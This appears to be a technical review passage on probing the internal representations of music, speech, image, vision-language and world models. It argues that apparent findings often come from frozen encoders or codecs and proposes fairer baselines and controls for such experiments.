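Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Do music generation models encode music theory?*, compared a music generator with its own codec. They synthesised SynTheory, seven sets of audio clips that each vary one musical concept while holding the others constant or balancing them. The chord set, for example, has 13,248 clips, covering major, minor, augmented and diminished chords on all 12 root notes, in three inversions and on 92 instruments. For tempo, they trained the probe on the middle 70% of speeds and tested it on slower and faster ones.

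They fed four seconds of each clip to MusicGen, averaged the hidden states over time, trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer and kept the best layer. They did the same with the codec's output and with handcrafted features computed from the sound using fixed formulas. One is the mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band. The combined handcrafted features add a summary of timbre and the energy in each of the 12 pitch classes. The table gives accuracy, or R-squared for tempo, with the number of possible answers in brackets.

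| Concept | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | Codec alone | Mel spectrogram | Combined handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes (12) | 0.897 | 0.866 | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.941 |
| Intervals (12) | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Scales (7) | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.897 | 0.972 |
| Chords (4) | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.879 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Chord progressions (19) | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.330 | 0.723 | 0.868 |
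| Tempo | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.785 | 0.947 |
| Time signatures (8) | 0.911 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.827 | 0.833 |

The language model seems to add a great deal to what the codec provides, above all for scales and chord progressions, but the comparison is uneven. Six of the 19 progressions consist of the same four chords in different orders, and averaging the codec's frames over time removes most of the information about order. The language model processes the frames in sequence, so its later hidden states can reflect earlier chords, and averaging those states keeps some of that information. The codec's average also has only 128 numbers, against 1,024 or more for the language model. The codec has one advantage, because Wei and colleagues used its output before quantization, when it still contains detail that is lost in the four symbols per frame.

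The handcrafted features are a better baseline because they include each measurement's spread and its change from frame to frame, as well as its average. The average change is the last frame minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so it keeps a little information about the order of the frames. These features equal or beat all three sizes of MusicGen on notes, intervals, scales and chords, so the probe scores for these four concepts are not evidence that the generator learned any music theory.

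MusicGen does better on concepts that unfold over time. The small model's lead on chord progressions, 0.942 to 0.868, was measured on about 3,100 test clips, so sampling error cannot explain it, although the medium-sized model scored only 0.870. The lead on time signatures was measured on 180 clips and is about two standard errors. Jukebox, an older generator, provides stronger evidence, with 0.971 for chord progressions, 0.993 for tempo and a perfect score for time signatures.

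Wei and colleagues accept that the handcrafted features do about as well as MusicGen overall, and they call for harder tests, such as clips that vary in both tempo and chord progression. They did not probe Jukebox's codec or a generator with random weights. A random network that reads frames in sequence might also recover some of the order that is lost when frames are averaged. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) cites later work in which chords and pitches became easier to read from MusicGen's deeper layers. This suggests that MusicGen adds computation beyond the codec's, but Chrupała and colleagues also saw probe scores rise with depth in an untrained recurrent network.

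### Phonemes and speakers in speech units

Many speech language models take units as input instead of codec symbols. To make these units, a developer runs recordings through a pretrained encoder, such as HuBERT or WavLM, and groups its output vectors into $k$ clusters. The number of the cluster nearest to each vector becomes the token for that moment of speech.

Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, trained 51 speech language models on such units, with $k$ between 125 and 5,000. They also matched the units to phonemes, without using a language model, by measuring how much of each unit's time falls on each phoneme. With 125 or 250 units, most units specialised in particular phonemes, most clearly for vowels, silence and consonants such as "s", "f" and "m". Phonemes that sound alike tended to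 share units. They present these results as heat maps without an overall score, but the pattern is clear enough that the units alone would give a phoneme probe on any of their language models a high baseline.

They conclude that vocabularies of up to 1,000 units work best. With their smallest language model and WavLM units, the loss per unit was 2.05 with a vocabulary of 500 and 4.21 with a vocabulary of 5,000. As with text tokenizers, these losses are not comparable across vocabularies. Assigning every unit equal probability would give losses of 6.2 and 8.5, respectively, so the model improves on that baseline by about the same amount in both cases.

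They did not test whether the units identify the speaker, but Nguyen, Sagot and Dupoux (2022) had done so in *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?*, with up to 2,000 units. Their classifier had to identify which of 40 speakers was talking using only the units, and guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. To measure phonetic errors, they compared a sound such as "aba" with another "aba" and an "apa", and counted how often the wrong one was closer. The last column shows how often a language model trained on the units assigned a higher probability to a real word like "brick" than to a non-word like "blick".

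| HuBERT units | Speaker identified | Phonetic errors | Real word preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.4% | 14.0% | 62.9% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 9.2% | 76.8% |
| 200 | 61.6% | 7.6% | 81.5% |
| 500 | 68.4% | 7.7% | 83.1% |
| 2,000 | 73.2% | 11.0% | 81.6% |
| Vectors before clustering | 99.6% | 4.2% | |
| True phonemes (40 symbols) | 10.0% | 0% | 92.2% |

Clustering removes much of the speaker information, but with 500 units a classifier can still identify the speaker about two-thirds of the time. If a probe can identify speakers from a language model trained on these units, the result therefore needs to be compared with a baseline trained on the unit sequence. The HuBERT vectors are the same in every row from 20 to 2,000 units, so the differences in the first two columns come only from the choice of $k$.

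The word test shows how hard it can be to separate the encoder's contribution from the language model's. On separate test data, the language model trained on 500 units scored the real word higher 83.3% of the time. But the HuBERT network that supplied those units reached 79.1% by itself when Nguyen and colleagues used it as a language model. HuBERT had already learned a good deal about words, and its units may carry some of that information. The last row of the table is better evidence that the language model can learn words itself, because it reached 92.2% with phoneme labels, which do not indicate which sequences form words.

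### Different information at different codec levels

For models that read codec symbols, the floor also depends on which of the codec's levels they receive. Each level encodes the error left by the levels before it, which doesn't by itself separate phonemes and voices into different levels. Some developers create this split by training the first level to imitate a speech encoder. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) reports that in one such codec, SpeechTokenizer, the speaker's identity was barely visible at the first level and prominent at the fourth, a judgement based on two-dimensional maps of 24 speakers.

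Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 codecs in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*. They rebuilt speech from the first level, the first two levels and so on, and used trained classifiers to judge each version. On average, the classifiers' judgements of the speaker's sex settled after the fewest levels, followed by fluency. Judgements of emotion, accent and sounds such as laughter needed more levels, and those of age and voice quality needed the most. These results show what a decoder and a classifier can recover together, which may be more than a linear probe could read from the symbols.

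The codec Mimi, whose first level imitates WavLM, has had a closer look. A language model trained on Mimi's symbols may inherit phonetic structure that began in WavLM, two networks earlier. Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, measured how much of the uncertainty about the phoneme disappears once the first-level symbol is known:

$$\text{PNMI} = \frac{I(\text{phoneme};\text{symbol})}{H(\text{phoneme})}$$

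For one sentence read by 58 people, the result was 0.84, compared with about 0.22 with randomly assigned symbols. Each symbol occurred with its most common phoneme 89% of the time on average, and each phoneme was spread over the equivalent of about six symbols.

With so little text, a symbol that stood for one particular syllable would also produce a high score. Results from a second sentence suggest that this partly explains the score. For most phonemes that occur in both sentences, the symbols used in one hardly overlapped with those used in the other. The average divergence was 0.61 out of a possible 0.69, compared with 0.14 when Saloev and colleagues shuffled the observations between sentences. Mimi's first level therefore seems to encode sounds in context. A language model could still contribute by learning which of these symbols belong to the same phoneme.

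### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion generates images in a compressed space. Its frozen autoencoder represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as a latent, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. The main model, a denoising network, starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into an image.

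Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for the layout of the scene inside the denoising network. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Two other vision models labelled the finished pictures, one by outlining the most prominent object and the other by estimating how far away each part of the scene is. Linear probes then predicted these labels from each self-attention layer at each step. The score for the outline is the Dice coefficient,

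$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ is the predicted area and $B$ the labelled one, so a perfect match scores 1. For depth, the score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Probe on | Foreground (Dice) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder layer, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
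| Autoencoder layer, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Chen and colleagues tested the front-end only at a self-attention layer inside the autoencoder. They did not report a probe on the raw latent, which the denoising network receives as input, and that control is still missing. A probe on the four numbers at one latent position can hardly compete with one on 1,280 features. Each cell in the network's best layers covers a 4 by 4 block of latent positions, so a fair control would give the probe at least those 64 numbers. They might reveal quite a lot about the foreground, because many pictures have a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

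By the last step, the autoencoder's layer gives most of the foreground score but much less of the depth score. At that stage, the claim that the denoising network computes depth is therefore better supported than the claim that it computes the foreground.

The random-weight baseline for the foreground may be too easy to beat. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted each outline by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally, and the shifted outline still overlapped the original with a median Dice of 0.46, well above the random network's 0.30. Guessing that the object is near the middle might therefore also beat the baseline, though it is unlikely to reach 0.85.

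The probe could already outline the object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. The model that supplied the foreground labels could not find the object in these noisy pictures, and the depth model failed until step 11. A probe on the autoencoder's layer also failed at step 5, so the autoencoder does not supply this early structure in a linearly readable form.

But the same timing could have a less interesting explanation. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, and subtracting all of that noise gives a rough estimate of the finished picture. Even a blurred estimate could show where the object will be. Running the two labelling models on this estimate, instead of on the partly cleaned latent, would test whether the hidden states contain more information than the estimate does.

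Chen and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probe finds by changing the hidden states until the probe predicted the shifted outline, then letting the network continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They made this change in the first five steps, because later changes no longer moved the object. Across 1,855 new pictures, the object's outline matched the shifted one with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. The same method applied to depth in the first three steps lowered the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. This is good evidence that later computation depends on these hidden states, but it does not show where the information came from, since a network can use structure whether it inherited or computed it.

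### Discrete symbols from a frozen video encoder

In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached a quantizer to the output of V-JEPA 2, a frozen video encoder, to interpret it. V-JEPA 2 had learned by predicting the internal vectors of hidden parts of a video. It produced 1,568 vectors for each of 48 short videos, which together showed five kinds of action. A trained linear map compressed each vector to 256 numbers, and the quantizer replaced the result with the nearest of eight codebook entries. Liu then compared, across actions, how often each entry was the most common one in a video.

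The same symbol was the most common one in all the archery videos, about 90% of the bowling videos and about 70% of the marching videos. Liu reports p-values of 0.00012 for archery against bowling and below $10^{-10}$ for archery against marching.

These p-values greatly overstate the evidence. Each action had only about ten videos, so the difference between archery and bowling amounts to a single video. The test gives 0.00012 if the 16 frames sampled from each video count as separate observations. If each video counts once, Fisher's exact test gives 1.0 for archery against bowling and 0.21 for archery against marching. Liu concedes that the observations are not independent and that the effective sample size is close to the number of videos.

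Even with enough videos, it would be unclear what the symbols reveal. Liu argues that all their structure belongs to V-JEPA 2, because the encoder was frozen and the quantizer never saw the action labels. Any real difference between actions in how often symbols occur must have passed through the encoder, but the encoder may only have passed it on from the pixels. The archery videos were shot outdoors and the bowling videos indoors, so differences in colour could be enough to explain it. Liu used random noise as the baseline input, which contains no actions to tell apart. An untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 given the same videos would be a more useful control.

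The quantizer creates the division into discrete symbols and, as Liu acknowledges, would divide even a smooth cloud of vectors into cells. Only one of the three training settings Liu tried produced a stable codebook, with five of the eight symbols in use. An earlier version that averaged the vectors within each time step used only 5% of the codebook and showed no significant difference between archery and bowling. The speech units also depend on the quantizer's settings. Units made from the same HuBERT vectors identified the speaker 24% or 73% of the time, depending on the number of clusters. The case for attributing the grouping to the encoder's output would be stronger if the same videos stayed together across quantizers with different random seeds and codebook sizes.

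## Frozen vision encoders in vision-language models and world models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Most developers build one by joining an existing vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of vectors, to an existing language model. A small trained network called a connector maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space, where they take the place of token embeddings. Many world models, which predict how a scene will change, also start from a pretrained vision encoder.

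In both designs, the encoder processes the whole image before the main model receives anything, so a probe inside the main model may detect something the encoder computed.

### What the patch grid and position vectors impose

The vision encoder has an input stage of its own. For a patch $i$ with pixel values $p_i$, a vision transformer starts from

$$x_i = E\,p_i + s_i$$

where $E$ is the patch embedding and $s_i$ is the position vector.

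A vision transformer can learn about images without a trained patch embedding. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, and a common size of vision transformer also uses vectors of 768 numbers, so the embedding matrix is square. A random square matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so it loses no information about the patch. In 2021, while developing MoCo v3, a method for training vision transformers without labels, Chen, Xie and He froze the patch embedding at its random starting values. This made training more stable and slightly improved accuracy.

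This argument fails for narrower networks. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision transformer that reduces the 588 values of a 14×14-pixel patch to 192 numbers. Its patch embedding has to discard some information, and training can affect what it keeps.

The position vectors are the same for every image, so a probe can read a patch's row and column at layer 0 even if the image is blank. These vectors can also affect the encoder's output. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traced grid-like patterns in the output of several vision transformers to their position vectors. The patterns made the features less useful for tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. A researcher who finds a regular spatial pattern in a model's features should therefore check whether a blank image produces it too.

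Averaging over patches creates the opposite problem. At layer 0, the average over all patches is

$$\bar x = E\,\bar p + \bar s$$

where $\bar p$ is the average patch and $\bar s$ is the same for every image. If an object on a plain background moves by exactly one patch, $\bar x$ does not change. A probe on the averaged layer 0 will therefore do badly at locating objects, although the separate patch vectors contain their locations. Later layers can combine what a patch shows with where it is, so some of this information may survive averaging there. Comparing averages across layers would then exaggerate what the network adds.

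### Blocking attention in the encoder and the language model

A patch of fur is hard to recognise as a cat's ear without seeing the rest of the cat. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used this to test which network in a vision-language model takes a patch's surroundings into account. They used 2,840 body parts in 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animals, and studied several models that all use the same 24-layer version of the vision encoder CLIP.

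They read the hidden states at each patch with the logit lens. This method multiplies a hidden state by the matrix that the language model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The score for a body part is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log k}{\log |V|}$$

where $k$ is the rank of the part's name at the patch where it ranks highest, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, a score of 0.8 means that the name came about eighth. Guessing does not score zero. A random ranking would average about 0.1 for a single patch and about 0.35 for the best of 20 independent patches.

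Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. The table shows the results for the largest model, LLaVA-1.5 13B.

| Attention in CLIP | Attention in the language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.8 or higher on average |
| Normal | Blocked | Slightly lower |
| Blocked | Normal | Much closer to normal than to the bottom row |
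| Blocked | Blocked | Much lower |

The second row suggests that CLIP normally puts the necessary context into the patch vectors. This result doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution, because the language model's feed-forward layers still process each patch. The third row shows that the language model can supply much of the context when CLIP does not. The two models with 7 billion parameters recovered less of the loss.

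How much the encoder and the language model each contribute therefore depends on the quality of the visual vectors. A language model that adds little to good vectors can add a lot to poor ones, so an experiment that damages the encoder measures what the language model can do, which may be more than it does with an intact encoder.

How much the language model can recover depends on which CLIP layers lose their attention. In the 13B model, blocking attention in the last six layers made almost no difference, while blocking it in the last 18 did about as much damage as blocking it in all 24. Leaving only the first six layers intact therefore hardly helped, so the attention that the language model cannot replace seems to take place somewhere in layers 7 to 18. Takishita and colleagues instead conclude that CLIP's first six layers extract something the language model cannot replace.

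CLIP's own text encoder did much worse than the language model at naming the parts from CLIP's visual output, although both depend on the same vision encoder. A poor result with one model that uses the encoder's output is therefore weak evidence that the output lacks the information.

### Visual information before and inside the language model

With an undamaged encoder, a researcher can probe the language model's visual input and compare it with the model's later layers. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) did this for LLaVA-OneVision 7B in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They studied value vectors, which hold the information an attention head passes on when another position attends to an image patch. The question cannot affect these vectors because the image comes before it and each position can draw only on earlier ones.

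The developers fine-tuned the SigLIP encoder along with the language model, so it was not frozen. Liu and colleagues also tested the original SigLIP. Each task has its own measure, and higher scores are better on all of them.

| Task | Language model's visual input | Best value vectors | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining similar objects in several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
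| Outlining objects by class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points on similar objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The value vectors scored 2 to 9 points higher than the visual input on every task. The comparison favours the value vectors because Liu and colleagues took their best result from all heads and layers, while the input gives only one result. This selection could explain some of the smaller gains. But the segmentation scores rose gradually up to layers 14 and 15 before falling, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

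The language model never receives the original SigLIP's output, so that output would be the wrong baseline for measuring what the language model adds. The original SigLIP beats the value vectors on the first three tasks, so a researcher who used it as the baseline would conclude that the language model adds nothing on those tasks. It also beats the fine-tuned encoder's output on all six tasks, which suggests that the joint training made some visual information harder to extract.

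Another of their experiments separates the language model's contribution more cleanly. They put text before the image, so the language model can use the text when it processes the image patches. The encoder never sees this text and its output stays the same, but the value vectors improved on three tasks, including outlining a described object. The change must have happened in the language model, although the added text supplied some of the information.

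Better visual information does not guarantee a better answer. Liu and colleagues found that for a third of the artistic style questions in one benchmark, the language model contained the correct information but did not use it in its answer.

### Swapping the vision encoder

Swapping the frozen vision encoder in a vision-language model is closely analogous to swapping a tokenizer. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026) attached each of 15 frozen encoders to the same language model, Vicuna-7B. All the encoders had learned to classify ImageNet photographs at the same resolution, and each gave the language model 196 visual tokens. For each encoder, they then trained the connector and the language model on the same 665,000 examples. The table shows seven of the encoders.

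| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Questions about images | Locating described objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.8 | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 57.2 | 13.9 |
| MaxViT-T | 83.4 | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| MaxViT-L | 84.9 | 57.3 | 10.8 |
| MambaVision-L2 | 85.3 | 56.9 | 31.2 |
| VMamba-T | 82.6 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| VMamba-B | 83.9 | 61.4 | 27.9 |

The choice of encoder mattered much more for locating objects than for answering questions. Across all 15 encoders, scores ranged from 10.8 to 39.2 on locating objects and from 53.7 to 62.4 on answering questions. VMamba, which scans the image in several directions instead of using attention, did best on both.

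ImageNet accuracy did not predict either score well. MaxViT-L classified photographs more accurately than the smaller MaxViT-T but was worse at locating objects. Measuring how easily a linear probe reads an image's category from an encoder is therefore a poor way to predict what else a language model can get from it.

A low score can also come from how the networks are joined. When Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla used encoders further trained to detect objects, the location score was 47.9 with VMamba-S but only 14.9 with the slightly smaller VMamba-T. They found that some encoders were sensitive to the shape of the input image or the design of the connector, and that adjustments could fix such collapses, so the information may have been in the encoder's output despite the low score.

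The experiments all used one random seed, so the table does not show how much the scores vary between runs. The scores also measure only the models' answers, and the language model's weights differ in every combination because it was trained separately with each encoder. To find out whether an internal structure depends on the encoder, a researcher would have to train the same probe on activations from each of the 15 models.

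### Visual tokens that look like words

The method a researcher uses to read visual tokens heavily affects whether the tokens appear to have a meaning in words. *LatentLens* compares three methods that need no training, each of which finds the five best matches for a visual token from a different set of reference vectors.

| Method | What it compares the visual token with | Tokens judged interpretable |
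|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | The input embedding table | 32% |
| Logit lens | The matrix that scores possible next tokens | 24% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of words in about 3 million short captions | 68% |

The percentages are averages over 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested. To judge each token, GPT-5 was given the five matches and the image with the patch marked. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one match described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. It agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

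In nine purpose-built models, LatentLens found that 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at almost every layer, including the input. The tokens changed little from layer to layer. With the logit lens, and OLMo as the language model, under 25% were interpretable in the early layers and 60% to 80% in the late ones. This rise is therefore at least partly due to the logit lens, which works best close to the output, rather than to the language model gradually turning images into words.

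At the language model's input, only the encoder and connector have processed the image. In these nine models, the encoder and language model were frozen, and the connector handled each patch separately. Anything a visual token contains about other patches at that point must therefore come from the encoder. The connector did not need to be complicated, since replacing its three layers with a single linear map changed the interpretable share by only 0.2 percentage points.

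Tokens can be interpretable even if the encoder never learned from text. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and its tokens were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP. Training on captioning had taught the connector to map DINOv2's output towards the language model's representations of words. When the researchers instead trained the connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%.

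The judge still accepted 38% of the tokens, even though none of the best matches were the same as before. The captions mostly describe visible objects, so some of their words might suit a photograph by chance. Judging each token against the matches for a different image would show how often this happens.

Visual tokens at the language model's input tended to resemble text hidden states from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those from its first layers. The researchers call this the "Mid-Layer Leap" and suggest that the connector maps visual tokens to the meaning of words in context. This is consistent with the encoder having already combined information from across the image, but the similarity does not show that the encoder performed the same computation as the language model.

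Low scores can also be misleading. In three existing vision-language models, the interpretable share dropped sharply at some layers. A November 2026 update traces these drops to a few text vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. After the researchers standardised each dimension of the visual and text vectors separately, the share stayed between roughly 50% and 80% at all layers. They have not tested whether the meanings LatentLens finds affect the models' answers.

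### Counting coloured blocks

The choice of probe mattered just as much in an October 2026 experiment on 14 frozen vision encoders. Each object was made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks and pictured from two opposite sides. The first probes took as input the average of an encoder's patch vectors over the image. They could recover overall quantities, such as the number of blocks or of different colours, but they got the count of every colour right for at most 3.5% of objects.

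Shuffled labels served as a control, but they cannot show what the encoder added to the pixels. For example, counting pixel colours might be enough to recover the number of colours.

The averaged probes had trained on only about 100 objects, so the researchers did not take the 3.5% as proof that the encoders lacked the counts. They trained new probes on 800 objects and let them attend to individual patches. On the output of Qwen3.5-27B's encoder, such a probe got all the counts right for 61.7% of objects. On the connector's output, which is the language model's input, the figure was 65.0%.

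The counts reached the language model in a form that a modest probe could extract, but the complete vision-language model answered correctly only 3.0% of the time. Fine-tuning only the language model raised accuracy to 68.6%. A probe inside the fine-tuned language model might well find the counts, but only probe accuracy above 65.0% would suggest that the language model had made them easier to read.

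### Physical state in world models

A world model has two main parts. An encoder turns the current image $o_t$ into a vector or set of vectors $z_t$, and a predictor uses $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ to predict the next state:

$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

Researchers often test whether a model understands a scene by probing $z_t$ for physical quantities, such as an object's position. $z_t$ comes from the encoder alone, so if the encoder is frozen, the probe would give exactly the same score with an untrained predictor.

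Maes and colleagues compared their LeWorldModel with two other world models, DINO-WM and PLDM, in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, while PLDM and LeWorldModel train the encoder together with the predictor. The table gives the correlation between the true values and the predictions of linear and nonlinear probes.

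| Quantity | DINO-WM, linear / nonlinear | PLDM, linear / nonlinear | LeWorldModel, linear / nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| Block's position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Block's angle | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |

The frozen encoder has the highest linear correlation for all three quantities, although it was never trained on the task. With nonlinear probes, the three models are almost equal, so each contains the information, and the linear scores mainly reflect how each encoder arranges it.

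Correlation can also be high when a probe's predictions have a constant offset or the wrong scale, whereas either error lowers R-squared. For the agent's position, the linear probe on DINO-WM had a mean squared error of 1.89, compared with 0.05 for LeWorldModel, even though the DINO-WM probe's correlation was slightly higher.

LeWorldModel planned better than DINO-WM in Push-T despite its lower linear correlations, but DINO-WM did slightly better in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Linear readability of the current state therefore did not predict which model would plan better.

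### Object position in a video autoencoder

An encoder that has only learned to compress video can score very highly on linear probes. Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, probed several encoders on simulated robot tasks. One was the autoencoder of the video generator Wan2.2, which learned to reconstruct pixels. Another was their own encoder, which started from the weights of the video encoder V-JEPA 2.1 and was then trained together with a world model and a robot controller. The table gives the R-squared of the probes.

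| Encoder | Object position, LIBERO / RoboTwin | Object velocity, LIBERO / RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 video autoencoder | 0.972 / 0.157 | 0.610 / 0.105 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.992 / 0.408 | 0.765 / 0.400 |
| DINOv3 | 0.994 / 0.428 | 0.816 / 0.361 |
| Trained with the world model | 0.996 / 0.431 | 0.848 / 0.412 |

In LIBERO, the autoencoder already scores 0.972, so a world model can improve on it only slightly. Training added only 0.004 to V-JEPA 2.1's score for object position. A researcher who probed only the final encoder would see 0.996 and might credit the world model with understanding where objects are.

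The same autoencoder reached only 0.157 in RoboTwin, where Zhao and colleagues used randomised scenes. The gap may arise because objects in a LIBERO task tend to start in similar places, so a probe could do well by recognising the task and predicting the usual position. This would resemble the latitude probes that mostly identified countries. Predicting the average object position for each task would show how much of the 0.972 this explains. Other differences between the benchmarks, including the robot and the objects, could also contribute to the gap.

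The image itself also contains information about object position. Kutluozen and colleagues could read it almost perfectly from the raw pixels of their drawn scenes, and fairly well from a DINOv3 encoder with random weights.

A probe may recover velocity even if the encoder does not predict motion, so its success is not clear evidence of learned dynamics. A still image does not show velocity directly, yet DINOv3, which learned from still images, reached 0.816 in LIBERO. A probe with features from several frames could calculate velocity from the change in position. With a single frame, it could use the fact that robots in demonstrations often move in similar ways from similar positions.

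### Testing what the predictor has learned

A low prediction error is not enough to show that a world model has learned dynamics. Zhao and colleagues explain why with a simplified model of the encoded state,

$$Z_t = \alpha_s S + \alpha_d D_t$$

where $S$ is the part of the scene that stays the same and $D_t$ is the part that moves. A predictor that just copies the current state forward has an average squared error of $\alpha_d^2 v$, where $v$ is the average squared change in $D_t$ from one frame to the next.

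If the encoder trains with the predictor, the encoder can reduce this error by making $\alpha_d$ smaller. Halving $\alpha_d$ cuts the error to a quarter, although the predictor has learned nothing and the encoder now represents motion less strongly. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of variation due to change over time shrank during training. Two changes to the training objective slowed this decline and raised the robot's success rate on altered LIBERO tasks from 30.4% to 36.9%.

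A frozen encoder rules out this shortcut because $\alpha_d$ cannot change, but copying can still give a low error if most of the scene stays still from one frame to the next.

Probing the predicted state $\hat z_{t+1}$ is more informative than probing $z_t$, since the predictor had to produce it. Zhao and colleagues probed both, and in LIBERO they could read the velocity of the robot's hand with an R-squared of 0.90 from the encoder's output and 0.76 from the predicted states. But the predictor also receives the robot's actions, which largely determine how the hand moves, so a fair baseline for the 0.76 would be a probe on the current state and the actions together.

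Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's predictions by measuring surprise, the distance between the predicted and actual next state. In three simulated environments, surprise rose sharply when objects jumped to random positions, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object changed colour. They take this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. However, a predictor that just copies the current state would also produce high surprise at the jump, as long as the encoder represents position. The smaller rise for colour could also come from the encoder, if it represents colour only weakly.

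Planning is a harder test for a copying predictor. LeWorldModel tries out many sequences of actions and looks for the one whose final predicted state is closest to the encoded goal $z_g$:

$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_H} \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

If the predictor ignored the actions, every action sequence would have the same cost and the search could not rank them. Planning can therefore succeed only if the predictions depend on the actions in a useful way. The encoder still affects the result, because it determines which states count as close to the goal. To measure the predictor's contribution, a researcher could keep one frozen encoder and compare the trained predictor with simpler ones, such as a linear map from the current state and action to the next state.
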